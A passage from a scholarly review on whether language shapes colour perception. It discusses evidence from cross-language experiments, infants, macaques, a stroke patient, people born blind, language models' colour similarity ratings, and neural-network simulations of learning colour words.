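This design avoids some of the objections to Winawer's. Colour names could not help participants answer, since knowing that something is *ble* does not reveal which way it points, and there was little time to name anything. The result has also been replicated in a second language with the same distinction, though by the same laboratory. But the blink itself seems to arise quite late. Brain activity in about the first 150 milliseconds is much the same for targets that people report and targets they miss,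 and the two diverge after about 200 milliseconds, when the brain selects what to attend to and store. The brain might therefore select a pair of colours with different names more often, even if the pair looks no different from how it looks to a German.

Maier and Abdel Rahman answer that an earlier brain response, which begins before selection, predicted the Greek speakers' advantage. But early responses to these same shades of blue and green vary with lightness, so they need more careful interpretation after the Smolensk results. In any case, phenomenal structure concerns how alike the two blues look, which is a separate question from how often people notice the triangle.

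### Teaching adults a new boundary

Greeks and Germans differ in more than their colour words, so differences in their colour perception may have other causes. A training study avoids this problem because the experimenter decides who learns what. In 2002, Emre Özgen and Ian Davies reported that adults who had practised dividing an existing colour category in two became better at telling apart shades on either side of the new boundary. The result fits the idea that learning a language changes children's colour perception in the same way over several years.

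Practice alone also improves colour discrimination, so Grandison and colleagues (2016) tested whether the improvement after category training is greatest at the new boundary and whether it extends to the smallest differences a person can see. Participants' thresholds improved with practice, but after category training they were no better at the new boundary than beside it. Signs of a category effect appeared only in a task with plainly visible colour differences. Training therefore seems able to produce the kind of advantage Winawer found without any extra improvement in thresholds at the boundary.

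A lasting change in how people see should persist even when they cannot use the new words. Maier and Abdel Rahman (2024), in *Transient and Long‐Term Linguistic Influences on Visual Perception*, ask whether newly learned names for objects affect perception only while the names are active or also by changing what people have stored in memory, and report that the brain's responses shift as the memories consolidate. Maier (2019), in *Précis of Language, Meaning, and Visual Perception*, describes an earlier experiment in which people learned categories of unfamiliar objects from labels alone, from knowledge about the objects, or from both. The same comparison would be useful for colour, because a person who learns a new colour word usually also learns that the distinction matters to somebody.

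### Appearance, attention, memory or decision

Suppose a Russian speaker silently names Winawer's three squares. If the wrong answer lies across the boundary, she names two squares *sinij* and one *goluboj*, and the two with the same name are the two that look the same. If she names all three *sinij*, the shared name suggests that they all match, and she has to overcome this before she can press the right key. She will be slower in the second case even if every pair of blues looks exactly as it does to an English speaker. Rehearsing digits would remove the difference because she could no longer name the squares.

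Alternatively, Gary Lupyan has proposed that an active colour name temporarily warps perceptual space, making colours with different names look more different. On this view, too, the effect should vanish when people silently rehearse digits. Verbal interference therefore shows that language is involved during the task, but not at which stage of processing.

Christoph Witzel and Karl Gegenfurtner found that people could not see smaller differences at the boundaries between colour categories than elsewhere, but people did respond faster to larger differences when these crossed some of the boundaries. Practised participants, who respond faster overall, did not show this category effect consistently. Witzel and Gegenfurtner favour the explanation that people attend to the distinction their language makes. Roberson, Hanley and Pak found the same pattern with a boundary that exists in Korean but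 not in English. *Language and Color Perception* notes that Korean and English speakers had the same thresholds, but only Korean speakers showed the category effect.

Equal thresholds do not show that colours look equally different to speakers of different languages, because a threshold measures the smallest difference a person can detect, while similarity judgments concern differences that anyone can see. Two blues could look further apart to a Korean speaker even if the threshold were the same. *Increasing magnitude of color differences amplifies category effects* reports that boundaries between colour names matter more as the difference between the colours grows, although this did not hold for the boundary between purple and pink. This is hard to reconcile with Winawer's result, in which the advantage existed only for pairs of more similar colours.

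Each design rules out some alternative explanations. Keeping all the colours on the screen mostly removes the need for memory, which older cross-language studies could not do. When a task has a right answer, people cannot break a tie by picking the pair with the same name. If the response has nothing to do with colour, as with the triangles and the oddball circles, naming should not bias the decision. None of these designs rules out attention, because a person may attend more to a contrast that her language marks even if she has no use for it.

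Cueing people with words doesn't remove it either. In *Colour Terms Affect Detection of Colour and Colour-Associated Objects*, Forder, Taylor and colleagues (2016) presented a target to one eye while rapidly changing patterns in the other eye kept it out of awareness, sometimes for minutes. Colour terms affected when people detected the target. A word can do this by preparing the brain to look for something, and the experiment tested the effect of a word someone had just encountered, not of the vocabulary she grew up with.

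Martinovic and colleagues recommend showing people identical colours and changing only the task, so that they compare the colours either with each other or with a memory or a word. If category effects appear only in the second task, they arise from the comparison with a memory or a word. To study phenomenal structure, one would also want similarity ratings from speakers of both languages, with and without the verbal interference of rehearsing digits. Winawer and colleagues cite studies in which verbal interference disrupted the usual differences between languages in such ratings. This suggests that any effect words have on similarity occurs while people are using them, and that speakers of different languages have more similar colour structures when they are not.

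### Infants

Infants are the obvious group to test because they have no words to use. *Infants look longer at colours that adults like* describes a 2017 study in which Skelton and colleagues showed infants aged four to six months one hue for eight trials and then a new one. Separate groups of infants saw each of 13 pairs drawn from 14 hues. Infants get bored and look longer at something they take to be new. If they look longer at some new hues but not at others that are just as far from the old one, they seem to treat those others as more of the same.

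By this test, infants divided colours into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. Kuriki, Yang and colleagues (2016), in *Cortical Representation of Color Categories in Prelingual Infants*, found a related pattern in the brain. At five to seven months, areas towards the side and back of the head responded more when a display alternated between blue and green than between two greens, but the primary visual area at the very back did not. Adults also responded more to the alternation between blue and green, and their response was no stronger on the left side, where most people process language, than on the right.

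These infants did not learn the boundaries from colour words. They may still have learned something about colour, since by four months they have seen many faces, and many toys and clothes chosen by adults who have colour words. The looking task also tests recognition memory rather than appearance, because the infant compares the new hue with one no longer in view. If memory simplifies a colour to the nearest typical blue, an infant could fail to react to a change between two blues that she would see if both were in front of her.

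### Monkeys

Macaques have colour vision very like ours but no language. For *The origin of color categories* (2024), Garside, Chang and colleagues trained four macaques to look at a coloured disc, wait up to 0.9 seconds and then pick the same colour from four options by looking at it. The colours were 64 evenly spaced hues of equal brightness and saturation. The monkeys completed 209,456 trials. The researchers rewarded only exact matches, so they did not teach the monkeys any categories.

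An animal that has a category of green should misremember nearby hues as closer to typical green than they were. A standard analysis of such errors finds about four categories in English speakers. In four monkeys it found two, centred on peach and teal, and each monkey showed signs of both.

But the choice of colour space could also explain the drift towards teal. The hues were evenly spaced in a space that people designed to match perceived differences, and the match may not be exact. If several of the hues around teal look nearly the same to a monkey, there are more hues on that side to mistake for the correct one, and the errors will drift towards teal even without a category there.

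The two explanations predict different confusions. If teal is a category, a monkey that has seen a hue at the category's edge should often pick one nearer the centre, and seldom make the opposite mistake. If the hues are just crowded together, mistakes should be about equally common in both directions. Garside and colleagues fitted both models to the data, along with a simpler one in which no part of the colour circle is special. The table gives each model's score, which falls with better fit and rises with complexity, so lower is better. Only scores in the same row can be compared.

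| Data | Nothing special | Categories | Uneven spacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four monkeys together | 199,416 | 198,616 | 197,402 |
| One monkey, CA | 97,200 | 96,962 | 95,853 |
| Human adults, from an earlier study | 76,577 | 76,191 | 76,912 |

Uneven spacing best accounts for the monkeys' results and categories for the humans', although Garside and colleagues think both affect how people perceive colour. They conclude that macaques share no colour categories, and that humans probably need something like language to agree on theirs.

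Monkey CA had a third cluster of errors, around pea green, and there the confusions did run more in one direction than the other. Garside and colleagues call this a private category and rely on it heavily as proof that their method would have detected shared categories if the monkeys had had any. But even for CA, uneven spacing fits the data as a whole better than categories do, so the proof depends on one patch of the colour circle in one animal. Human results on a similar four-choice task are somewhat reassuring, though each person did too few trials for the same modelling.

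Monkeys also differ from people in more than language. These four were given no reason to agree about colours, whereas people in a community have many. The experiment does show fairly directly that monkeys can perceive the *order* of colours without words, because they confused each hue mostly with its neighbours, all the way round the colour circle. Garside and colleagues take this to mean that colour ordering may be innate, but the animals were adults living among fruit and coloured toys, so they could equally have learned it by looking.

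### A man who lost his colour names

Siuda-Krzywicka, Witzel and colleagues (2019), in *Color Categorization Independent of Color Naming*, studied RDS, whose stroke left him unable to reliably name the colours he saw, though he did much better with black, white and grey. The stroke had damaged colour areas on the left side of his brain and cut off the matching areas on the right from the language system. RDS could still sort colours into categories. If sorting depended on the language system sending names back to the visual cortex, he should have found it as hard as naming.

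RDS was an adult with decades of practice at naming colours, and he may well have developed his categories through that practice. His case shows that colour categories can outlast access to colour names, but it doesn't show that they can form without names. He is also only one patient, and his results differ from those of the people with semantic dementia who had trouble grouping colours. Rogers and colleagues add that these patients could still name red, green, blue and yellow but had difficulty with secondary colours, and that their perception and short-term memory were worse for hues between the primary red, green and blue.

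RDS lost the link between seeing a colour and naming it, while the dementia patients lost the underlying knowledge. These cases suggest that sorting colours depends on knowledge that people can use without finding the word. This fits the cross-language studies of adults only loosely, because Winawer's effect disappeared when people couldn't use words. Sorting colours into groups and rapidly matching two blues may draw on different resources.

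### Putting infants, monkeys and RDS together

The findings from RDS and the infants are evidence against the idea that people need to call up a name to group colours. They don't rule out a role for language in forming adult categories, because RDS had already learned colour words and the infants had not yet learned them. It is also hard to explain why infants seem to have common colour categories without language while monkeys do not.

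The conflict may be partly an artefact of how researchers measure categories. Infants look longer at a new hue if it falls in a new category, but also if it just looks more different from the old one. Kuriki's team equalised the colour differences in a standard colour space, but Garside's data show that such spaces can contain errors that look like categories. Both monkeys and human adults also tend to err away from the hues that most strongly excite or suppress the signal from the eye's short-wavelength cones. So infants and monkeys may both perceive hues as unevenly spaced around the colour circle, with the widest gaps in similar places, and people may later put boundaries between colour words in some of those gaps.

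Researchers could check this with infants by showing each pair of colours in both orders. If infants have a category of blue, a borderline blue followed by a typical one should have a different effect from the reverse order. The order should not matter if they are only responding to a wide gap between the colours. If infants have true categories, then human categories can form without words, and the monkeys' lack of them must come from some other difference between the species.

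The results are compatible with vision and language contributing different things. Vision, whether inherited or trained by looking, could supply the order of colours and make some steps larger than others. Communities could then settle on how many groups to recognise and where they end, which would explain why Russian and English can differ over blue while their speakers agree that it lies between green and purple. This gives language a substantial role in colour categories. There is much less evidence that language shapes the similarities among colours, which is consistent with the stable similarity ratings of children who are still learning the words.

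Garside and colleagues suggest an experiment that would separate the effect of language from the effect of needing to agree. Researchers could make a colour distinction useful to a whole group of monkeys, for instance by letting one range of greens mark food and the next range mark nothing, and see whether the monkeys come to share a colour category. If they did, a common purpose would be enough to produce a shared category, and words would be only the way humans arrive at one.

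## What words alone teach about colour, in people born blind and in language models

Adults who take part in colour experiments have usually spent decades seeing colours and talking about them, which makes it hard to tell what language has contributed. Someone who has been totally blind from birth can learn about colour only through language. If she judges red to be more like pink than like blue, what other people say and write must contain that similarity in some form. The same applies to a language model trained only on text.

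Blind people and language models are both imperfect tests of what words alone can teach about colour. A blind person has a brain that evolved for seeing, and her other senses can help, since she can feel that embers are hot and hear people call them red. A language model has no such help, but it is trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. If a model recovers the structure of colour, we learn only that the structure is in the text, but if a blind person does, we also learn that people can pick it up from an ordinary amount of conversation and reading.

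### Colour similarity without sight

Marmor (1978), in *Age at Onset of Blindness and the Development of the Semantics*, gave 48 college students the names of colours and asked them to judge how similar the colours are. Sixteen had been blind from birth, 16 had lost their sight at about the age of 15, and 16 could see. A scaling program turned the judgments into maps. In all three groups the names formed a circle, running roughly from red through orange, gold, yellow, green, turquoise, blue and purple to violet.

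Shepard, who had pioneered this kind of scaling, later worked with Cooper on *Representation of Colors in the Blind, Color-Blind, and Normally Sighted* (1992), in which people ranked all the pairs of nine colour names by similarity. The rankings of everyone with any colour vision produced a colour circle, but those of the totally blind participants all fell outside the range found among people with normal colour vision.

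Both results can be right. If one blind person misplaces turquoise and another misplaces gold, the group's map may still be a good circle even though neither person's own map is. Marmor's finding is about what blind people know on average, and Shepard and Cooper's shows that individuals can be some way from it.

*How the Blind "See" Colour* (Saysani, 2017) was partly a response to such inconsistencies. People born blind and people who lost their sight later both produced maps close to the colour circle, first with basic colour words and then with more descriptive terms. Saysani also had them rate the colours on scales between opposed adjectives. These ratings correlated with the dimensions of the maps made by people born blind, who may therefore place colours partly by the qualities they associate with each one.

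A few facts are enough to build a colour circle. The order of the rainbow puts the names in a line from red to violet, and anyone who also knows that red and blue paint make purple can join the ends. A blind child who learned both facts at school could later judge the similarity of most pairs of colours about right, without having absorbed anything subtle from the way people use colour words. The similarity studies therefore cannot distinguish explicit teaching from the kind of learning that distributional semantics describes.

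Some associations are better evidence of learning from usage, because hardly anyone teaches them. *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* (Barilari, de Heering and colleagues, 2018) reports that people who had been blind since early in life also think red is heavier than yellow, though less strongly than sighted people do. In *How the Blind Hear Colour* (Saysani, 2019), people matched tones to colour names, and those born blind chose much the same pitches as sighted people, except that they did not distinguish red from green. Many people born blind also associate red with heat and blue with cold, and *Learning about color from language* (Liu, van Paridon and Lupyan, 2025) investigates how they could have learned this from language. Language seems to pass on many of these associations, though it conveys some only weakly and others not at all.

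### What blind people know about the colours of things

John Locke thought that a person born blind could never really understand colour. Marina Bedny's group at Johns Hopkins University has tested this idea by asking people about the colours of objects. *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly* (Barratt, 2021) describes one of these studies, led by Judy Kim, which compared 20 people born blind with 19 sighted people. The researchers asked what colour an object was, why it was that colour, and how likely two objects of the same kind were to have the same colour.

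The blind participants sometimes gave a different colour, but their answers to the other questions were very similar to sighted people's. Indiana Public Media's *How Blind and Sighted People Understand Color* (2022) describes a blind person who said that polar bears were black and explained that this helped them to absorb heat and stay warm. The colour is wrong, but the reasoning is sensible, because black things do absorb heat well. The National Eye Institute's *Blind People Can’t See Color but Understand It the Same Way* (2021) reports that both groups also understood why two bananas are likely to be the same colour.

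The participants might have heard about bananas from other people, so the researchers also described imaginary objects on a remote island, which nobody could have heard about, and asked how consistent their colours would be. Blind and sighted people again reasoned in much the same way, which suggests that the blind participants had learned general principles about why things have colours.

An earlier study by the same team makes it even less likely that blind people simply store descriptions. It compared what 20 blind and 20 sighted people knew about the size, shape, texture and colour of animals. Sloat's *Scientists Discover How Blind People Know So Much About Appearances* reports that the two groups disagreed most about colour. Yet sighted people found colour the easiest feature to put into words. If blind people learned about appearance mainly by remembering what others said, they should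 have known most about colour.

They seem instead to have worked out the answers from what kind of animal each one is. Someone who knows that a robin is a bird can infer that it has feathers and two legs, but not that its breast is red. This also explains why the same people could be unreliable about the colour of a polar bear but good at predicting whether two bananas would match in colour.

*Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes a study by Connolly and colleagues in which most blind participants accurately named the colours of fruit and vegetables, but a few did not. Even those who knew the colours did not use them when sorting the items into groups, which suggests that someone can know that a tomato and a strawberry are both red without seeing them as more alike for that reason.

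Interviews give similar results. *Non-visual colour*, a study of how people without colour vision deal with colour in everyday life, found that all the participants knew a good deal about colours and had colour preferences. But it also reports that colour was more abstract to those who had never seen it, and not very important in their personal lives.

### Two kinds of colour knowledge in the brain

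Sighted people can learn about colours both by seeing them and by hearing about them, so their brains might store this knowledge in two ways. Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Two Forms of Knowledge Representations in the Human Brain*, looked for both by comparing sighted people with people who had been blind since birth or early childhood. Some brain regions supported knowledge of objects' colours only in the sighted, while a region in the upper front part of the left temporal lobe supported it in both groups. *Dual coding of knowledge in the human brain* takes this and related findings as evidence that sighted people have a store of knowledge derived from language as well as one derived from the senses.

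Other work suggests that the brain stores language-derived knowledge of colour as abstract knowledge. Alfonso Caramazza told the Harvard Gazette (2019) that in people born blind, "red" produced responses in the same areas as "justice". *Neural representation of visual concepts in people born blind* likewise links the upper, outer part of the front of the temporal lobe to knowledge that does not depend on the senses. A more central part responds more strongly to things that people can perceive, whichever sense they use.

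This division may not apply to everything visual. In *Neural specialization for ‘visual’ concepts emerges in the absence of vision*, sighted and blind people compared the meanings of words such as "flash" and "sparkle". The early visual areas of the sighted participants responded no more than they did at rest, and the two groups differed little anywhere in the cortex. Colour words have activated visual areas in some studies of sighted people, and nobody knows why colour should be different. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* notes that the visual cortex of people born blind responds to language, so their brains differ from those of sighted people in more than the absence of colour experience.

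The two stores may also depend on each other. According to Scimex's *Language shapes how visual knowledge is stored in the brain*, researchers compared how well 33 stroke patients and 35 healthy people matched objects to their typical colours. They also measured the nerve fibres that connect language areas to the part of the visual system involved in colour. Stronger connections were associated with clearer representations of objects' colours in that visual area and better performance. The paper itself, *Object knowledge representation in the human visual cortex requires a connection*, concludes that storing this knowledge in the visual cortex requires a link to the language system.

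"Requires" is too strong as a general claim about brains. Zhao, Xin and colleagues (2024), in *Object color knowledge representation occurs in the macaque brain*, report that macaques represent the typical colours of objects although they have no developed language system. Human brains may still come to rely on language for this. Even if they do, the stroke study is about memory for the colours of objects, and a patient who has forgotten that roses are red might still see red and pink as just as similar as before.

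### Asking language models about colour

The early tests of language models also used colour words. In 2021, Mostafa Abdou and colleagues compared text-trained models' representations of these words with the positions of the corresponding colours in CIELAB, a colour space in which distances roughly reflect perceived differences. The two structures matched better than chance, and more closely for warm colours than for cool ones. Part of this difference seemed to come from how people use the words, for instance in set phrases.

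Raja Marjieh and colleagues asked GPT models to rate similarities in six kinds of sensory material, including colours, musical pitches and tastes. The models' ratings correlated with people's in all six, and their colour ratings reproduced the colour wheel. For colour the correlation reached 0.8, but the test used only 23 colours, and even with a correlation that high, the models could differ from people on many individual colours.

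In *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*, Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2024) therefore matched colours by the stricter method, which uses only the relations between colours and no labels. They took the ratings of colour pairs from their online experiment with 93 colours and asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate the same pairs.

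Kawakita and colleagues gave the models each colour as a hex code, the notation that web designers use. A code's three pairs of characters set the amounts of red, green and blue light that a screen emits, so #FF0000 is pure red, with no green or blue. In the prompt, they told the models that people had described pairs of colours by their hex codes, and asked for a dissimilarity rating from 0 to 7 without an explanation. They ran the full set five times for each model and averaged the answers.

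The codes themselves contain a good deal of colour structure. Someone who had never seen a colour could treat the three amounts as coordinates and calculate the distance between any two colours. Pure red is 361 units from pure blue and 279 from a standard pink (#FFC0CB), which correctly places red closer to pink than to blue. But red is only 255 units from black, so the calculation wrongly places it closer to black than to pink. To test whether the models were only calculating such distances, the researchers also aligned the human ratings with distances in this RGB space and in CIELAB.

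| Compared with people with typical colour vision | Correlation | Colours matched, out of 93 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 85 (91.4%) |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11 (11.8%) |
| CIELAB distances | 0.71 | 4 (4.3%) |
| RGB distances | 0.60 | 5 (5.4%) |

GPT-4's correlation is only a little higher than CIELAB's, but GPT-4 matched 85 colours and CIELAB matched only 4. The models' answers clearly did not come from either formula alone. GPT-4's 91% match rate is also far above the 51% that Kawakita's group found between two groups of human viewers. This does not show that GPT-4 is more like people than they are like one another, because the human table used here averages the ratings of all 426 typical viewers and so contains much less noise than tables based on 128.

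GPT-3.5's 11 matches are about as many as one would expect if its only information were which of the eleven basic English colour words applied to each shade. Its errors are consistent with this, since it mostly confused similar colours. GPT-4 must have had much finer information, and the source of that information needs explaining.

GPT-4's close match to people's answers may have come from images. GPT-3.5 learned only from text, whereas Kawakita and colleagues say that GPT-4 may reflect both text and visual data. But GPT-4 was also larger and generally more capable, so comparing the two models cannot separate the effect of images from that of size. Two findings count mildly against images as the explanation. Marjieh and colleagues found that training on images did not particularly improve GPT-4's performance on the visual tasks. And when Kawakita and colleagues showed a version of GPT-4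 patches of colour instead of codes, its answers matched people's slightly less well. Taniguchi and colleagues consider the cause of the close match unknown, and would like to see whether a model could achieve it through visual learning alone.

The other possibility is that the information came from text unlike the talk a blind child would hear. Many web pages list hex codes beside colour names, and others explain how to calculate perceived colour differences. GPT-4 could have turned each code into a name such as "salmon" or "navy", then adjusted its rating using the numbers. The comparison with RGB and CIELAB rules out reliance on either formula alone, but not a mixture of names and formulas. The blind participants in Marmor's study heard only names. A fairer comparison would give a text-only model the same names, or measure how its ratings change when the training text contains no colour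 tables.

Kawakita and colleagues also note that the people in their study came from an English-speaking region and that the models probably learned mostly from English. Some of the agreement may therefore depend on a shared language. They studied only the models' answers, because they had no access to GPT-4's internal representations. A system can give human-like ratings without storing the colours in a human-like arrangement, just as a student can calculate distances between cities without picturing a map.

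Language models may also do better on colour than they would on other senses. In a broader study published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025, Qihui Xu and colleagues compared models' ratings of about 4,400 words with ratings from two large surveys of people. Agreement was best on features that have little to do with the senses or movement, such as how pleasant something is. It was worse on sensory features and worst on motor ones, such as how much an action involves the hands or the mouth. Models that had also learned from images were closer to people on visual features.

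These ratings differ from similarity judgments, because one can rate how much people experience a lemon by sight without knowing that its yellow is close to orange. Still, the results suggest that text contains more information about some kinds of experience than others. People often discuss and tabulate colours, but they rarely describe what their fingers do when they tie a knot. Most leading models now learn from images as well as text, so testing newer models will not settle how much language contributes by itself. It would be more informative to compare models of similar size and quality that differ only in whether they were trained on images.

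### Do models of pictures and models of text converge?

Huh and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, offer a more ambitious explanation of why a model trained on text should get colours right. They propose that as models grow and improve, their internal representations become more alike, whatever their design and whether they learn from pictures or words. They think this happens because all the models are learning about the same world. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes the idea as one underlying reality with many projections. On this view, a photograph of a rose and a sentence about it are projections of the same thing, and a good enough model of either pictures or text will recover the reality behind them.

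Huh and colleagues tested this with pictures and their captions. For each picture, they found which other pictures a vision model placed nearest to it, then checked whether a language model placed the matching captions nearest to that picture's caption. Better language models agreed more with vision models, but the agreement reached only about 0.16 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference. For colour, they found that a structure learned from which colours occur near each other in photographs resembled the perceptual one, as did a structure taken from language models' colour words.

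*A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) cites work by Gröger and colleagues showing that measures of which items are close neighbours support the convergence hypothesis, while measures of overall shape give it only limited support.

The difference matters for phenomenal structure because a vision model and a language model could match on nearest neighbours even if only one of them represents the hues as a circle. If we cut a circle of twelve hues between red and purple and lay it out as a line, ten of the hues keep the same two nearest neighbours, so the line and the circle would score as very similar on a measure of neighbours. But red and purple, which were side by side, are now further apart than any other pair. Kawakita's method is a harder test because it uses every distance, though it has been applied to colour ratings from two models and not to the broad range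 of materials that Huh and colleagues have in mind.

Philosophical critics question whether convergence between models shows that they have found the structure of the world. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that the models may only have found the same statistical patterns in their data. The paper raises the disjunction problem. If an internal state becomes active for horses, and also for cows on a dark night, it might represent horses and sometimes be mistaken, or it might correctly represent horses-or-cows-at-night. The pattern of activity alone cannot settle which. Agreement between two models does not settle it either, because both could share that state. The paper suggests strengthening the hypothesis by considering how a system uses its representations in tasks.

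This modest reading is the natural one for *A theory of platonic representations in language models*, which trains small models on artificial languages that share high-level grammatical rules but differ in their low-level ones. These languages don't describe anything outside themselves, so anything the models' representations have in common has to come from the shared rules.

### Structure that perceivers put into language

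Taniguchi and colleagues accept that vision models and language models resemble each other, but explain it differently. They point out that the evidence comes mostly from captioned pictures, and that the resemblance is clearest where the pictures and words are closely related. People wrote those captions to describe what they saw. If collective predictive coding is right, people produce much of language in the same way, by describing what they perceive, so language models should resemble vision models.

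*Generative Emergent Communication* (2025) develops this into a two-stage account. First, people encode their internal representations in language. A language model then learns to predict the resulting text, and in doing so reconstructs the relations among the representations that produced it. The paper compares the text a society leaves behind to a fossil record.

The paper claims more than its argument supports when it says that the model's structure "necessarily mirrors" the human one. Because all the model's information comes through language, it can recover only what language preserves, and people leave out what they don't care about, what they can't put into words, and what everyone can already see. A model may also predict text well without recovering everything that language does preserve. The account is more plausible if it predicts partial recovery, which is what the evidence shows.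 Xu's models did worse on sensory and motor features, and the descriptions of soap, rock and toys in Liao's study conveyed the kind of material far better than the individual object.

The two explanations share a causal chain in which the world shapes perception, perception shapes text, and text shapes the model. Huh and colleagues emphasise the world at the start of the chain, and Taniguchi and colleagues emphasise the people in the middle. The explanations differ where human perception departs from the physical world, as it does with colour. The GPT models reproduced the colour wheel, which no one could derive from wavelengths alone.

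Cameras record three bands of light because people have three kinds of colour receptor. Photographs are therefore adapted to human eyes, so vision models trained on them do not show that the colour wheel exists independently of people either. A good test would be to train one vision model on ordinary photographs and another on images from sensors like a bee's, which can detect ultraviolet but not red. If the colour structure in language models resembled that of the first model much more closely, it would come largely from human perceivers. If it resembled both equally, the shared world would be the better explanation.

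Marjieh and colleagues found that GPT-4 named colours differently in English and in Russian, broadly as speakers of the two languages do. This fits the idea that a model inherits the habits of a particular community. However, the finding concerns where colour names change, which everyone agrees is a matter of language, and not how similar the colours look. Comparing models with brains does little to decide between the explanations. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* argues that if the Platonic hypothesis is true, the changes that make models more alike should also make them more like brains. But a model that inherits its structure from human speakers should also come to resemble human brains.

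### Knowing a structure without seeing it

Blind people and language models show that language contains the structure of colour and that one can learn about it from words alone. This does not show that the structure originates in language. A person who has never been to a city can learn its layout from a street map, although the streets came first. On Taniguchi's own account, language contains the structure of colour because perceivers put it there. The success of language models is therefore evidence for upward organization, the influence of perception on language, and provides little support for downward constraint.

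Colour-blind people are a better test of downward constraint, because they know how all the colours relate and can also see some of the differences between them. Shepard and Cooper tested people with three types of colour blindness twice, once with colour names and once with the colours themselves. Their rankings produced the ordinary colour circle when they had only the names, but the circle collapsed along the red-green dimension when they saw the colours. As in Kawakita's experiment, knowing that red and green are very different did not stop the two from looking alike.

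Language may still affect how colours look, since knowing the words does not tell a colour-blind person which patch is red. Saysani supplied that information by printing the right name on each colour card. The red-green dimension immediately expanded to somewhere between the collapsed version and the full circle that people produced from names alone.

The light reaching their eyes was much the same in both conditions, so the words must have changed either how the cards looked or how people rated them. The second explanation is simpler, since a person may rate cards labelled "green" and "red" as different even if she cannot see a difference. The result therefore weakens the case for treating similarity ratings as a direct measure of experience, at least when the names are shown.

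People with typical colour vision can get nearly the same colour circle from words as from sight, so we cannot tell from their ratings which of the two it came from. Macaques can get the order of colours from sight and experience without words, while blind people can learn much of it from words alone. Neither finding shows whether a sighted person who grew up without colour words would see red as closer to blue, or further from pink, than the rest of us do.

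## Simulations in which agents learn with and without language

A researcher can train an artificial network on pictures, copy it, teach words to only one of the copies, and then show both the same pictures again. The copies start out identical and receive the same sensory input, so a consistent difference between their internal representations must come from the words. Nobody can make this comparison with children. The researcher can also vary the language instead of removing it, for instance by teaching one copy a single word for blue and the other copy two.

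### Colour categories without colour words

*Emergent color categorization in a neural network trained for object recognition* (de Vries, Akbarinia and colleagues, 2022) tests whether object recognition alone can produce colour categories. It examines ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network that had learned to sort photographs into 1,000 classes of object without being taught any colour words.

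De Vries and colleagues adapted a method from research on pigeons. Experimenters had trained the birds to match colours to one of three samples, then tested them on new colours to see where they switched from one sample to the next. Different training colours gave similar switching points, which suggests that the birds had colour categories. The researchers froze the network and replaced its last layer with a new one, which learned to sort images by hue. Each image showed a written word, used only as a shape with many edges, in a single colour. The training colours came from a few narrow bands of the hue circle. The researchers then tested hues from the whole circle and noted where the answers changed. They repeated this with four to nine training bands, shifting the bands along the circle.

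About seven borders mostly stayed where they were when the bands moved, whereas they should have moved too if the network represented hue as a smooth continuum. In a comparison with two simulated extremes, the pattern overlapped by 74% with that of a network taught seven colour categories directly and by 48% with that of one whose borders followed the bands. Ten people who did a similar matching task also had fairly stable borders, with narrow categories between red and yellow and a broad one for green.

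Later layers can also use these categories. In another test, a new output layer learned to recognise 14 kinds of hand-drawn object, each filled with hues from its own narrow band. The network still recognised a drawing when the researchers recoloured it within the same colour category, but recognition usually dropped sharply when the new colour crossed a category border.

The network learned without colour words, but its training still depended on language, because people had chosen and named the 1,000 classes and labelled the photographs. An infant looking around a room gets no such labels. The main control was a network trained on the same photographs to distinguish natural from man-made scenes. Its colour borders did not resemble human ones, and de Vries and colleagues conclude that recognising objects matters. But the control had only two classes to learn instead of 1,000, so it may have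 needed less detail about colour. De Vries and colleagues also found that the distribution of colours in the photographs may partly explain the borders. Training a network to compress the photographs without labels would show how much of the result depends on the labels.

### One word for blue or two

In *How language modulates color perception in a brain-constrained deep neural network*, Rosario Tomasello (not the psychologist Michael Tomasello) and three co-authors add colour words to a simulated network with 12 areas modelled on parts of the human cortex. Six areas deal with hearing and producing speech, three with vision and three with hand movements. Each area has 625 excitatory cells, which fire when their input passes a threshold, and 625 inhibitory cells, which limit activity. The links between areas follow known anatomy.

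The network learns without feedback on whether its output is correct. It uses Hebbian learning, in which a connection grows stronger when the cells at both ends are active enough and weaker when only one of them is.

Each colour is a set of 22 active cells in the first visual area. Light and dark blue share five cells, as do light and dark green, while a blue and a green share about one. Each word is a set of 22 cells in the first auditory area and another 22 in the area that controls the mouth. In the first phase of training, each network received the colours and words separately, 1,000 times each, as if a child sometimes looked at the sky and sometimes babbled. The researchers then made two copies of each network and presented every shade another 1,000 times together with its word. The "English" copy had one word for both blues, and the "Russian" copy had a different word for each. Both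 had a single word for the greens.

Finally, the researchers activated each colour without its word and recorded how the rest of the network responded. They measured the Euclidean distance between the responses to two shades, which is zero if the responses are identical. The table gives the averages for 13 networks.

| Shades compared | Areas measured | Before words | English copy | Russian copy |
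|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two blues | Ten of the 12 | not given | 7.92 | 11.93 |
| Two blues | Visual only | 7.27 | 7.02 | 7.62 |
| Two greens | Ten of the 12 | not given | 7.05 | 7.08 |
| Two greens | Visual only | 7.18 | 6.76 | 6.75 |

Across ten areas, the two blues were 51% further apart in the Russian copy than in the English one. But these include the language areas, where seeing a colour now activates its word. Two words produce different patterns of activity there, so the distance would grow even if nothing changed in the visual areas. In the visual areas alone, the difference was about 9%.

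This smaller effect still looks real. The two blues moved apart when they had different words and closer together when they shared one, so extra exposure to the colours cannot explain both changes. The greens, which had one word in both copies, changed by almost the same amount in each.

Whether Russian or English changed vision more depends on the measure. The Russian copy moved slightly further from the starting point. But the number of visual cells that responded to both blues rose from about 5 to 14 in the English copy, while the Russian copy mainly gained about 3 cells that responded to only one of the blues.

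The researchers started with 16 networks but excluded three in which separate groups of cells had merged, comparing these networks to participants who fail to pay attention. However, merging is an extreme case of two representations becoming alike, so the exclusions may have affected the size of the result.

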